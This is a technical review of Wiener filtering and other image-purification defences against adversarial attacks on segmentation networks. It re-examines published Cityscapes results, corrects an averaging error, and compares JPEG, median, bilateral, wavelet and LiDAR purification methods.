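Computing the DFT of a Cityscapes image directly from its definition would take more than four trillion multiplications per colour channel. The fast Fourier transform reuses intermediate results and needs on the order of a hundred million operations per channel. The forward and inverse transforms for all three channels take roughly 0.7 billion operations per image. Applying the gains adds 6.3 million multiplications, one for each frequency bin in each channel.

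Kapoor and colleagues give no run time for the filter. They say ICNet can process 30 images per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each one. A graphics processor that performs trillions of operations per second should need only a few milliseconds to apply the filter, although moving the data through memory may take longer than the arithmetic. The filter takes the same time on clean and attacked images.

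The stored gains take about 25 megabytes at four bytes each, or half that if the program uses the mirror symmetry of the spectrum. They fit only one image size and one network. If the network changes, the defender has to rerun the attacks on the training images.

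## What the Wiener filter achieved on street scenes

Kapoor and colleagues tested their filters on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, mostly against filter-unaware attacks. Over six such attacks on ICNet, the combined filter raised the average mIoU from 40.24% to 45.88% and lowered the score on clean images by half a point. This improvement recovers only about a fifth of the mIoU lost to the attacks. The first version of the paper lists the scores for each attack. Some of its averages mask large differences between attacks, and one average is almost certainly wrong.

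### The attacks and the rival filters

The six attack settings are the same ones used to fit the combined filter. The attack budget was always 10 against ICNet but varied on the FCN, as it did in the fitting.

Kapoor and colleagues compared their Wiener filter with five other pre-processing defences that also leave the network unchanged. They took the settings for these five from earlier work or found the best ones by grid search.

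| Rival filter | What it does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Lossy compression | Quality 90 |
| JPEG 2000 | Compression with a newer format | Quality 400 |
| Non-local means | Averages pixels whose surroundings look alike | Search window 13 × 13, patches 3 × 3, strength 2 |
| Median blur | Replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood | 3 × 3 |
| Bit-depth reduction | Allows fewer grey levels | 5 bits |

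They also chained two filters, first the combined Wiener filter and then non-local means.

The comparison is slightly biased towards the combined filter because it was built from the same six attacks it was tested against, though on streets in other cities. The other defences use no information about any attack. The single-attack filters give better evidence of how Wiener filtering performs against attacks the defender hasn't anticipated.

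### Results on ICNet

The squared error in this table is the mean squared difference from the clean image, per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacked columns are averages over the six attacks at a budget of 10, and the Wiener filters were fitted at that budget.

| Filter | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked | Squared error, clean | Squared error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.25% | 40.24% | 0.00 | 78.76 |
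| Combined Wiener filter | 66.76% | 45.88% | 11.38 | 59.18 |
| Wiener filter for the momentum attack on cars | 65.54% | 48.16% | 23.99 | 65.96 |
| Non-local means | 65.50% | 46.04% | 8.61 | 60.71 |
| Median blur | 67.05% | 41.78% | 16.17 | 84.20 |
| JPEG | 66.99% | 40.96% | 13.92 | 82.50 |
| JPEG 2000 | 67.25% | 40.18% | 0.00 | 80.42 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 62.07% | 39.55% | 17.48 | 86.87 |
| Combined Wiener filter, then non-local means | 65.18% | 51.19% | 23.74 | 57.03 |
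| Oracle filter | 67.25% | 49.39% | 0.00 | 47.80 |

Kapoor and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method beats five existing ones. On ICNet, the filter fitted to the momentum attack does beat all five, but the combined filter gains 5.64 points against 5.80 for non-local means. In the running text, they round these gains to 6 and 5.8, which makes the combined filter appear better.

A difference of 0.16 points on 500 images may well be chance, and the table has no error ranges. The difference also depends on the mirror attack, against which non-local means reaches 55.20% and the combined filter 49.98%. Over the other five attacks, the combined filter averages 45.06% and non-local means 44.21%.

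The ranking is clearer on clean images, where the combined filter lowers mIoU by 0.49 points and non-local means lowers it by 1.75. How much this matters depends on how many frames an attacker perturbs. If we treat the mIoU over a mixture of frames as the weighted average of the clean and attacked scores, which is only roughly right, non-local means does better than the combined filter only when more than about 89% of frames are attacked. By the same estimate, the combined filter does better than no filter once about 8% of frames are attacked. Below that, its loss on clean frames outweighs its gain on attacked ones.

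A loss of 0.49 points may also matter more than it seems. It is an average over 19 classes, so the total loss is 9.3 points of IoU, and a blur would probably take most of them from thin or distant objects such as poles and far-off pedestrians. This is a guess, because the published tables don't give scores by class.

The chain of two filters gives the best result by a clear margin. It recovers 10.95 of the 27.01 points lost to the attacks but loses 2.07 points on clean images. The gain is nearly the sum of the filters' separate gains (11.44), so they seem to remove largely different parts of the perturbation.

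### Four attacks do nearly all the damage

The results for individual attacks differ from the average over all six attacks. In this table, "own filter" means the Wiener filter fitted to the attack in that row.

| Attack on ICNet | No filter | Combined | Momentum-cars filter | Own filter | Non-local means | Combined, then non-local means | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, cars | 20.23% | 28.82% | 32.53% | 32.53% | 27.20% | 35.87% | 35.97% |
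| Momentum, pedestrians | 20.39% | 29.14% | 33.18% | 33.05% | 27.49% | 37.07% | 36.53% |
| Metzen, cars | 64.61% | 65.94% | 66.07% | 65.48% | 66.45% | 66.46% | 65.77% |
| Metzen, pedestrians | 65.73% | 66.38% | 66.07% | 66.22% | 66.48% | 66.49% | 66.49% |
| Mirror | 42.87% | 49.98% | 53.75% | 46.60% | 55.20% | 59.65% | 50.31% |
| Mopuri | 27.65% | 35.02% | 37.37% | 38.96% | 33.44% | 41.65% | 41.27% |

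Against the attack of Metzen and colleagues, even a perfect filter could add only 2.64 points in the row for cars and 1.52 in the row for pedestrians. Including these rows pulls every filter's average gain towards zero. Without them, the combined filter raises the mean from 27.79% undefended to 35.74%, a gain of 8 points instead of 5.6. Non-local means denoising also gains 8 points, and the filter for the momentum attack gains 11.4.

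Dropping the two rows makes all the filters look better but the remaining damage look worse. After filtering, the mIoU is still more than 30 points below its clean value. Against the strongest attack, the combined filter recovers 8.59 of the 47.02 lost points, or 18%, which leaves the network at 28.82%, too low for driving a car.

The two rows also suggest that, at a budget of 10, the attack erased only part of its targets. A drop of 1.52 points in the mean over 19 classes is a total of 28.9 points of IoU, so the pedestrian score can't have fallen by more than that unless other classes improved under attack. ICNet averages 67% over all classes, so it almost certainly scores far more than 28.9% on pedestrians, and many of them must have remained in the segmentation. For cars the limit is 50.2 points, and networks of this kind usually score around 90% on them.

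We can't determine from the mIoU whether the filter restored the erased pedestrians. The combined filter raised the score by 0.65 points in that row, which could come from a 12-point gain in pedestrian IoU alone or from slight gains across all classes.

### Why the filter with the largest error gives the best maps

Among the Wiener filters fitted at a budget of 10, the one for the momentum attack on cars leaves the largest squared error, 65.96, but gives the best segmentation. The oracle has the smallest error, but the chain of two filters has a higher mIoU, 51.19% compared with 49.39%. Against the mirror attack, non-local means alone beats the oracle by almost 5 points. Kapoor and colleagues call the oracle an upper limit, which is true for image error but not for segmentation.

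The published errors contain enough information to see why. The error left after filtering is the image content that the filter removes plus the perturbation that it lets through. The first part is the squared error on clean images. If image and perturbation are uncorrelated, subtracting it from the attacked error gives the energy of the leftover perturbation. (A formula in the paper's supplement defines the error between the attacked and the filtered image instead, but the numbers don't fit it. JPEG 2000 hardly changes anything and would then have an error near zero, not 80.42.)

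| Wiener filter, with the budget used for fitting | Image content lost | Total error under attack | Perturbation left | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 78.76 | 78.76 | 67.25% | 40.24% |
| Metzen, pedestrians, 5 | 2.23 | 62.54 | 60.31 | 67.18% | 41.80% |
| Combined, 5 | 4.28 | 59.25 | 54.97 | 67.07% | 43.55% |
| Metzen, pedestrians, 10 | 4.38 | 59.11 | 54.73 | 67.12% | 43.22% |
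| Momentum, cars, 5 | 8.47 | 58.19 | 49.72 | 66.85% | 45.49% |
| Combined, 10 | 11.38 | 59.18 | 47.80 | 66.76% | 45.88% |
| Momentum, cars, 10 | 23.99 | 65.96 | 41.97 | 65.54% | 48.16% |

The mIoU under attack rises as the leftover perturbation shrinks, apart from two filters that are practically tied. It has no such relation to the total error. The two combined filters have nearly the same total, 59.25 and 59.18, but differ by 2.33 points of mIoU. (That the stronger one leaves 47.80, the same number as the oracle's total error, is a coincidence.)

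This supports the suspicion that leftover perturbation hurts the network more than lost image content does. If so, the standard gains filter too weakly for a network under attack. A filter that weights the perturbation more heavily, with the weight chosen to maximize mIoU, would probably do better, but the paper doesn't test one.

The same subtraction shows that the combined filter removes 39% of the perturbation's energy. The notches at the grid points can account for only part of that 39%, because the filter also weakens high frequencies in general. So the grid that stands out in the spectra probably holds well under half of the energy, at least at frequencies where the filter can suppress it. Correlation between image and perturbation would shift these figures somewhat.

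Structural similarity, a score from 0 to 1 that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, is less informative here. It rises from 0.89 to 0.94 with the combined filter and stays between 0.91 and 0.95 for every Wiener filter in the tables.

### Filters fitted to the wrong attack

Kapoor and colleagues also tried filters that don't match the attack in budget, in type or in norm.

To test a mismatch in attack budget, they fitted the combined filter at a budget of 5 and used it against attacks at 10. The mIoU under attack was 43.55%, a gain of 3.31 points, compared with 5.64 for the filter fitted at 10. The mismatched filter also lowered mIoU on clean images by less, 0.18 points instead of 0.49. Both differences are what one would expect from a weaker filter. The tables don't include a test of a filter fitted to a strong attack and used against a weak one.

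The paper's most encouraging result is probably that the filter fitted to the momentum attack on cars improved the score against all five attacks not used to fit it. The gains ranged from 0.34 points (Metzen, pedestrians) to 12.79 (momentum, pedestrians). It raised the score by 10.88 points against the mirror attack and 9.72 against the Mopuri attack, although neither has much in common with the momentum attack beyond the network they target.

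Kapoor and colleagues explain this by the frequency pattern that all the attacks share, but filter strength also explains much of it. The momentum filter is the strongest of the set, with twice the clean error of the combined filter, and it does better than the combined filter in every row but one. An attack's own filter beats the momentum filter only for the Mopuri attack, by 1.59 points, and for the Metzen attack on pedestrians, by 0.15, whereas it should come out ahead for every attack if matching the attack's pattern were important. Against the mirror attack, for example, the attack's own filter reaches 46.60% and the momentum filter reaches 53.75%.

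Both explanations could be true, since a filter has to be strong at the right frequencies. To separate them, one could scale all the filters until they remove the same amount from clean images and then compare them again.

The third mismatch was in the norm. Kapoor and colleagues tested filters fitted to max-norm attacks, which limit the change to each pixel, against a momentum attack on ICNet with a budget of 5,000 on the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares). They report that the Wiener filter again outperformed all other methods, but they show the result only as a chart.

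It is a fair test of the perturbation's shape, because attacks on this norm usually follow the gradient itself and not its sign. It is a mild test of strength, because a norm of 5,000 spread over a full Cityscapes image allows a mean squared change of only 4.0 per value, or about two grey levels. The mean squared change in the max-norm attacks averaged 78.76, roughly twenty times as much.

### The FCN and a wrong average

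On the FCN, Kapoor and colleagues report a gain of about 3 points for the combined filter, half of what they found on ICNet. The difference comes from an error in their table, which gives the undefended mean over all attacks as 28.56%. The six scores are 20.97, 20.65, 28.30, 31.39, 19.77 and 30.42, and their mean is 25.25%. Adding the clean score of 48.48% as a seventh value gives a mean of 28.57%, so the table's average evidently includes the clean score. The oracle's row has the same error, while the other rows correctly average only the six attacks.

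| Filter on the FCN | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked | Gain as published | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.48% | 25.25% (published as 28.56%) | | |
| Combined Wiener filter | 48.21% | 31.76% | 3.20 | 6.51 |
| Wiener filter for the momentum attack on cars | 48.12% | 31.92% | 3.36 | 6.67 |
| Non-local means | 48.03% | 29.17% | 0.61 | 3.92 |
| Median blur | 48.42% | 28.19% | -0.37 | 2.94 |
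| JPEG | 48.09% | 27.70% | -0.86 | 2.45 |
| JPEG 2000 | 48.48% | 27.41% | -1.15 | 2.16 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 46.39% | 27.38% | -1.18 | 2.13 |
| Combined Wiener filter, then non-local means | 47.78% | 33.84% | 5.28 | 8.59 |
| Oracle filter | 48.48% | 34.10% (published as 36.15%) | 7.59 | 8.85 |

The error understates the gain from the paper's own method, which is really twice the published figure. It also makes four rival methods look harmful, though each improves the score against all six attacks. The ranking stays the same, and the combined filter's 2.6-point lead over non-local means, the clearest advantage over a rival in all the tests, doesn't depend on the baseline.

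The JPEG 2000 result remains puzzling after the correction, because the filter leaves the FCN's clean score unchanged at 48.48% yet adds 2.2 points under attack. The four weakest filters all gain between 2.1 and 2.9 points, although they work in different ways. They may share some step that disturbs the perturbation, such as rounding the attacked image to whole grey levels before saving it, or the undefended score may come from a separate run. On ICNet, JPEG 2000 brought no such gain. If about two points on the FCN come from a shared step, the Wiener filter contributes 4.4 points there rather than 6.5.

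The attacks on the FCN also behaved differently. With a budget of 40, Metzen and colleagues' attack on cars lowered the mIoU from 48.48% to 28.30%. The 19 classes together lost 383 points of IoU, so at least four classes must have been affected, and the attack was no longer the inconspicuous one its inventors intended.

The nominal budget of 40 may overstate this attack's strength, though. Metzen and colleagues changed each value by one grey level per step. If Kapoor and colleagues kept that step size, 20 steps can't change a value by more than 20 levels. The clean-image results are weak evidence for this too, because the filter fitted to this attack at 40 lowers the FCN's score by 0.20 points, while the one fitted to the momentum attack at 10 lowers it by 0.36.

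It is unclear how far the FCN results apply to better networks, because this FCN scores 48.48% on clean images, while others have trained versions of the same design to more than 60%.

### The rivals could have been stronger

Two of the five rival defences offered little competition. At the chosen setting, JPEG 2000 gives clean images a squared error that rounds to 0.00. It changes attacked images slightly, raising their error from 78.76 to 80.42. The setting may limit the file size, so that clean images fit without loss and noisy ones don't. Either way, the comparison shows only that near-lossless compression is no defence, as one would expect.

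Bit-depth reduction seems to have been done by cutting off the last three bits of each pixel value, which does more damage than rounding. Both leave five bits, or 32 grey levels, but rounding to the nearest multiple of eight gives a mean squared error of about 5.5, whereas cutting off the bits gives 17.5 and lowers values by 3.5 on average, darkening the picture. The published error on clean images is 17.48. The darkening may explain part of the 5.18 points that ICNet loses on clean images with this method.

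JPEG and the median blur are fairer comparisons for the Wiener filter because all three change clean images by a similar amount. Their squared errors are 13.92 for JPEG, 16.17 for the median blur and 11.38 for the Wiener filter. Under attack, JPEG gains 0.72 points on ICNet, the median blur 1.54 and the combined Wiener filter 5.64, so the Wiener filter's advantage over these two isn't just due to stronger filtering.

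None of the five rival defences is a linear low-pass filter, such as a Gaussian blur or a Wiener filter fitted to random noise with the same energy as the adversarial perturbations. The tests therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from fitting the filter to the perturbations themselves. Such a low-pass filter would also reduce the high frequencies, but without notches. If it did as well as the combined filter, there would be no reason to attack thousands of training images to fit the combined filter.

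### How strong the attacks were

The strongest of the six attacks leaves ICNet with an mIoU of 20.23%, but other researchers have done far more damage with a smaller budget. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked two other networks on Cityscapes using plain PGD with a budget of 8. After 20 steps, the mIoU of PSPNet, which is more accurate than ICNet, fell from 73.98% to 0.61%, and that of DeepLabv3 fell from 73.82% to 0.84%. The results aren't directly comparable because the networks differ, but the gap is very wide.

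The attack's aim probably explains much of this. Plain PGD uses the true labels to raise the loss on every pixel, while none of the six attacks directly optimises for misclassifying as many pixels as possible.

Twenty attack steps can also be too few to test robustness. Gu and colleagues found that a PSPNet trained on three-step PGD attacks scored 17.3% after 20 steps but only 3.95% after 100. They warn that weak attacks give a false sense of robustness.

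The combined filter's effect on such an attack is unknown. It lets through 61% of the perturbation's energy, or 78% of its amplitude. By that crude measure, filtering an attack with a budget of 10 is like facing one with a budget just under 8, and plain PGD at 8 was enough to reduce PSPNet's performance to almost zero. To make a real difference, the filter would have to remove mainly the harmful part of the perturbation. It may do so to some degree, but the six attacks in the paper are too mild to show whether it does.

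### No replication so far

No independent group appears to have published a replication. Gu and colleagues cite the paper among other work on segmentation but don't test the filter. In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) review defences that clean the input of a segmentation network. They list image quilting, non-local means and a denoising autoencoder, but not the Wiener filter. They also complain that researchers design and test each defence for one type of attack. Kapoor and colleagues tested theirs more broadly, with six attack settings on two networks.

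*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) continues the testing of simpler filters against an attacker who doesn't know about them. It puts a Gaussian blur and a 3 × 3 median filter in front of a network that outlines nodules. The attacker computes each adversarial image once, on the undefended network. The paper argues that this is realistic when a hospital adds a filter without announcing it. Neither filter is fitted to a perturbation, so the results don't bear on the choice of gains for a Wiener filter.

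Repeating the ICNet experiments would take little effort, because the pretrained network and the dataset are openly available. With little extra work, anyone repeating them could also test the plain low-pass filter, report scores by class and include an attack on every pixel.

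## Other filters placed in front of a network

Kapoor and colleagues had to attack thousands of training images to fit their Wiener filter. Most other filters that researchers place in front of a network need no attacked images. Some are linear and have one gain per frequency bin, like the Wiener filter. Others vary the amount of smoothing by pixel or block, so their effect on a perturbation depends on the surrounding image.

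### Low-pass cut-offs and Gaussian blur

The simplest linear filter keeps all frequencies up to a limit and deletes the rest, so every gain is 1 or 0. If the image is stronger than the perturbation below the limit and weaker above it, the expected squared error in any frequency bin is at most twice that of the Wiener filter. The abrupt cutoff causes ripples along edges. Where the brightness jumps by 100 grey levels, the filtered image overshoots by about 9, which is close to the change made by an attack with a budget of 10.

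A Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, using weights that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ pixels. At a frequency of f cycles per pixel, its gain is

$$G(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}.$$

The blur's gain falls faster with frequency than that of a Wiener filter fitted to a perturbation with a flat spectrum. If both filters have a gain of 0.5 at the same frequency, then at three times that frequency the Wiener filter's gain is 0.1 (assuming the inverse-square law for photographs) and the blur's is 0.002. Neither the blur nor the cut-off has notches, so they can weaken a grid point in the perturbation's spectrum only by also weakening the image at neighbouring frequencies.

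### JPEG compression

JPEG cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform to each block. It divides each of the 64 coefficients by a step size and rounds to a whole number, which the decoder multiplies by the same step. The steps are larger for fine detail, which people see less well. Any coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero.

Rounding reliably removes a small perturbation only where the image has almost no content. Suppose the rounding step is 10 and the perturbation adds 3. If the image's coefficient is 31, the perturbation raises it to 34. Both values round to 30, so the perturbation disappears. But if the coefficient is 33, the perturbation raises it to 36, which rounds to 40 instead of 30, so the perturbation grows from 3 to 10. When the image's coefficients are spread evenly across the steps, this growth happens three times in ten,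 so the average perturbation after rounding is still 3.

The Cityscapes tests used JPEG at quality 90, where the standard quantization steps for brightness run from 2 to 24 and three quarters of them are below 18. A perturbation that changes the brightness of every pixel by 9 levels has coefficients of about 9, because the transform preserves energy. Many of these coefficients are larger than half a step, so rounding does not remove them even on a blank surface. This may be why JPEG hardly helped ICNet.

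### Median, bilateral and non-local means filters

A median filter works well on isolated wrong pixels, because one extreme value hardly moves the median of the window around it. But an adversarial perturbation changes nearly every pixel, often by the full budget. On a flat surface where every pixel is 10 levels too high or too low, the median is also 10 levels too high or too low. The filter can make such a pattern coarser but not weaker. Gao (2020), in *Improved Detection of Adversarial Images Using Deep Neural Networks*, also expects the noise to remain after median filtering, since the attacks modify all the pixels.

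The bilateral filter is a weighted average that leaves out pixels on the far side of an edge. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, give the formula as

$$\hat{I}(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q} I(q)\; G_{\sigma_s}(\|p-q\|)\; G_{\sigma_r}(|I(p)-I(q)|),$$

where p is the pixel to restore, q runs over its neighbours, both G are bell curves, and W makes the weights add up to one. The first bell curve gives less weight to distant pixels, as in a Gaussian blur. The second gives less weight to pixels of a different brightness, so its width σ_r has to lie between the size of the perturbation and the contrast of the edges. With σ_r at 30 grey levels, two neighbours that differ by 20 because of the attack still have a brightness weight of 0.80. Across an edge of 100 levels the weight is 0.004, and the edge stays sharp. Across an edge of only 25 levels,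 such as a dark coat against a dark wall, the weight is 0.71, and the filter blurs the outline.

Non-local means compares small patches instead of single pixels. For each pixel, it searches a larger window for patches that resemble the one around that pixel, and averages their centres. It smooths road surface strongly because many patches match, but barely changes a distant face, which has few matches. The filter tends to preserve a perturbation that repeats at regular intervals, because the best-matching patches tend to contain the same part of the pattern. The Wiener filter's notches remove such patterns, which could explain why the two filters worked so well in sequence on ICNet, though nobody has tested this.

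### The local Wiener filter

The local Wiener filter applies Wiener's formula to the pixels around each point instead of to each frequency. Let y be the pixel's value, m the mean of the window around it, v the variance in that window, and n the variance of the noise, which the user has to supply. If image and noise are uncorrelated, the image's own variance is v - n, and the gain SNR/(1 + SNR) becomes (v - n)/v. The restored value is

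$$\hat{x} = m + \frac{\max(v - n,\, 0)}{v}\,(y - m).$$

With a local variance of 100 and a noise variance of 25, the filter shrinks deviations from the mean to 75% of their size, so a pixel 20 levels above the mean ends up 15 above it. On smooth road with a variance of 30, deviations shrink to 17%. In a window split in half by an edge of 100 grey levels, the variance is about 2,500 and deviations keep 99% of their size. The filter therefore removes most of the perturbation on flat surfaces but almost none along outlines, where a segmentation network already makes most of its mistakes.

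### Wavelet methods

A wavelet transform splits an image into frequency bands but also records where in the picture each component lies. The simplest version, the Haar transform, takes each block of 2 by 2 pixels with values a and b above c and d, and computes four numbers:

$$LL = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d), \quad LH = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b+c-d), \quad HL = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-c-d), \quad HH = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b-c+d).$$

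LL is a half-size copy of the image, LH and HL respond to vertical and horizontal edges, and HH to diagonal detail. A defence can delete a band, multiply it by a learned factor, or set only its small coefficients to zero, and then transform back.

Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) report in *Trans-defense* that most of the perturbation lies in the three detail bands. This doesn't distinguish attacks from a perturbation with a flat spectrum, which would have three quarters of its energy there. They also warn that deleting these bands lowers accuracy on clean images, because the network uses them.

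The next table compares the filters on two simple patterns, each on a flat grey background. The first is a checkerboard of plus and minus 10 levels, like part of a perturbation. The second is a vertical line one pixel wide and 60 levels brighter than the background, like a distant pole.

| Filter | Checkerboard of ±10 | Line of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at half the highest frequency | Gone | 30, with ripples |
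| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | Gone | 24, spread sideways |
| JPEG, quality 90 | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| Median, 3 × 3 | Unchanged | Gone |
| Bilateral, 3 × 3, σ_s = 1, σ_r = 30 | ±1.2 | 52 |
| Local Wiener, 3 × 3, noise variance 100 | ±1.1 | 55 |
| Haar transform without HH | Gone | Unchanged |

The median filter does the opposite of what a defence should do, at least on these two patterns. Deleting HH looks ideal only because a checkerboard lies entirely in that band; a perturbation with random signs would have only a quarter of its energy there. The bilateral and local Wiener filters also benefit from the flat background. The local Wiener filter would remove less of a perturbation on top of the line, where its gain is about 0.9.

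### Tests on image classifiers

Wu, Yang and colleagues had already used a Wiener filter to defend classifiers in *Adaptive Wiener Filter and Natural Noise to Eliminate Adversarial Perturbation* (2020). They added random noise to the image and then applied an adaptive Wiener filter. The defence only processes the image, so the classifier needs no retraining. It scored between 90.68% and 94.93% against five attacks that weren't designed to counter it. A plain smoothing filter scored between 85.15% and 89.61%, so most of the benefit didn't require noise or local adaptation. When the attacker knew about the defence, its score fell to 53.15%.

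Gao used a Wiener filter to detect attacks. An unaltered network classifies the image before and after filtering, and a large change in its five most confident answers suggests an attack. The attacked images came from an earlier study, so the attacks were not designed to evade the filter. The Wiener filter detected 66% of one-step attacks and 68% of iterative ones, compared with 60% and 54% for a median filter. Half of the images were clean, so if these figures are accuracies, random guessing would score 50%.

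The comparison isn't quite fair to the median filter. In the tests on single attacks, Gao tried a fourth classifier, a support vector machine, only on the Wiener scores, and it gave the best result both times. With the three classifiers used for both filters, the median filter did better on one-step attacks, scoring 68% against the Wiener filter's 54%. Gao also uses the general Wiener formula for blurred images, with a constant in place of the noise-to-signal ratio. If the image has noise but no blur, this formula has the same gain at every frequency, so it only lowers the contrast.

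Stalder and colleagues presented stronger evidence at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. They add random noise to the image and then apply a bilateral filter several times. In their theory, the two steps stop different attacks. The noise pushes the image in a direction the attacker can't predict, which defeats perturbations that work only within a thin region of image space. The filter shrinks perturbations, which defeats those that work only at full size.

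Every network was trained together with its filter. The table gives accuracy for EfficientNet-B0, a standard convolutional classifier, on clean images and under a max-norm attack. The attack budget was about 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for Imagenet10, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Processing | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Imagenet10, clean | Imagenet10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
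| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 86.7% | 27.0% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 87.4% | 38.2% |
| Noise, then bilateral filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 86.6% | 37.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the bilateral filter is practically useless alone, but it adds 11 points when there is noise to remove. On Imagenet10, it helps on its own, but combining it with noise is no better than using noise alone. JPEG compression did somewhat worse than the bilateral filter in the CIFAR-10 tests.

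The combination also helps networks that already have adversarial training. One such network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, rose from 61.60% to 69.60%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than a point. This version ran the bilateral filter 80 times on each image. An attack tailored to the defence reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it. These tests make the combination the best-tested simple filter so far, although most of the benefit seems to come from the noise.

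Pramanick and colleagues replaced the fixed filter with a learned one. Their denoiser is a transformer that takes in the pixels and the wavelet bands at three scales and outputs a cleaned image. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 with 92.11% accuracy on clean images reached 74.81% under PGD with the denoiser in front. Retraining the network on denoised images raised this by about 8.5 points, to 83.29%.

The paper doesn't say whether the attacks took the denoiser into account, but the scores suggest they didn't. The attack budget was 0.05, or nearly 13 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. By comparison, the best network in Stalder and colleagues' tests, which needed far more training, reached 74.32% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8 grey levels.

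### Thin objects and exact boundaries

A filter can blur a photograph of a dog considerably before a classifier mislabels it, because a single label for the whole image can depend on large shapes. A segmentation network also has to get the outlines right. If it draws an object one pixel too narrow on each side, a car 100 pixels wide still has an IoU of 98%, but a pole 4 pixels wide has an IoU of only 50%, and both classes count equally in the mIoU.

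Smoothing affects narrow and pointed shapes most. Along a straight outline, a symmetrical blur spreads the edge but leaves its midpoint in place. At a right-angled corner, the object contributes only a quarter of the blurred value, compared with half along a straight side, so the apparent outline moves inwards. The 3 × 3 median filter removes the corner pixel because only four of the nine pixels in its window belong to the object. On a thin object, the two blurred edges merge and the contrast drops.

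Retraining can make up for part of this. A network trained on blurred images can learn where a boundary lies within a gradual transition. Huang and colleagues' classifier similarly recovered most of its accuracy on low-pass-filtered images after retraining. A retrained network can't recover a line that a median filter has deleted, though it may guess from context that a pole continues. The network used with the filters on Cityscapes was not retrained, so the losses on clean images include the effect of unfamiliar input.

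### Segmentation of medical scans

Tests on medical images are easier in this respect because the target is often one compact region. If a round nodule is 60 pixels across and the network draws its outline one pixel inside the true edge all the way around, the IoU is still 93%. Many of these studies instead report the Dice score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which is never lower than the IoU.

Park, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging*, used the Fourier transform to detect attacks but cleaned the images in the pixel domain. Their detector is a U-Net that learns to reproduce the spectra of clean brain scans. If it reproduces a new scan's spectrum badly, the system rejects the scan. Accepted scans go through a second network, the reformer, which moves them closer to clean scans before segmentation. Park and colleagues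 did not retrain the segmentation networks, and they computed the attacks on those networks alone.

The detector's score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random attacked scan has a larger error than a random clean one. It averaged 98.09% with spectra and 91.48% with pixels. But spectra gave only 53.15%, hardly better than guessing, when the zero frequency was in the corner of the array instead of the centre. Moving it to the corner doesn't change the information in the spectrum, but it splits the low frequencies between the four corners, where a convolutional network may process them badly. The advantage of the Fourier transform here seems to depend on how easily a particular network can process the data.

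The full system, with a U-Net as reformer, also gave the best Dice scores. DenseNet reformers did worse and sometimes failed to protect the network at all. The detector may account for part of the improvement, because it removes the scans that look most disturbed before they reach the reformer and the segmentation network. Rejecting images is more practical in a hospital, which can repeat a scan or ask a radiologist to look at it, than in a car, which can't do without its camera images for long.

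Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, built a wavelet filter into the network. It keeps the LL band, multiplies LH and HL by learned factors between 0 and 1, deletes HH and transforms back. The network then adds the filtered image's features to those of the original, which still has its HH band, so the filter can't completely block anything from reaching the later layers.

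Lu and colleagues trained the whole network with the filter and added noise inside its layers during training. The filter is an ordinary differentiable layer, so a standard PGD attack on the network would take it into account, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly. It describes the attack budget only as standard. The table shows Dice scores on ultrasound images of thyroid nodules, with each row adding one component.

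| Network | Clean | Max-norm attack | Euclidean-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 86.1% | 40.6% | 68.5% |
| With a layer that combines several scales | 88.5% | 50.2% | 76.3% |
| With noise during training | 88.2% | 62.8% | 83.3% |
| With the wavelet filter | 89.1% | 65.4% | 86.4% |

The wavelet filter adds 2.6 points under the max-norm attack, while noise during training adds 12.6. Lu and colleagues justify the choice of band with a separate test on clean images, in which deleting HH gave the best Dice score, 87.3%. Deleting LL, which holds nearly all of the picture, still gave 86.6%, slightly more than the 86.4% without any wavelet filter. This is possible only because the network also receives the original image. The test didn't include a version with all four bands, so it can't show that deleting HH is better than keeping it.

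### Purifying LiDAR scans

LiDAR, a laser scanner on a vehicle, measures distances in many directions. Some segmentation networks arrange these distances as an image. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, clean such an image y by looking for the image x that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - x\|^2 + \lambda R(x) + \mu\,\|\nabla_h x\|^2.$$

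The first term keeps x close to the input, the last penalises differences between horizontal neighbours, and R is a penalty that a small neural network learns. Without R, the solution is a linear filter with the gain

$$G(f) = \frac{1}{1 + 8\mu \sin^2(\pi f)},$$

where f is the horizontal frequency in cycles per pixel. At low frequencies this has the same shape as a Wiener filter for an image that follows the inverse-square law. The purifier is thus roughly a Wiener-like smoother with a learned correction. It alternates between the two parts five times and has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in the segmentation network.

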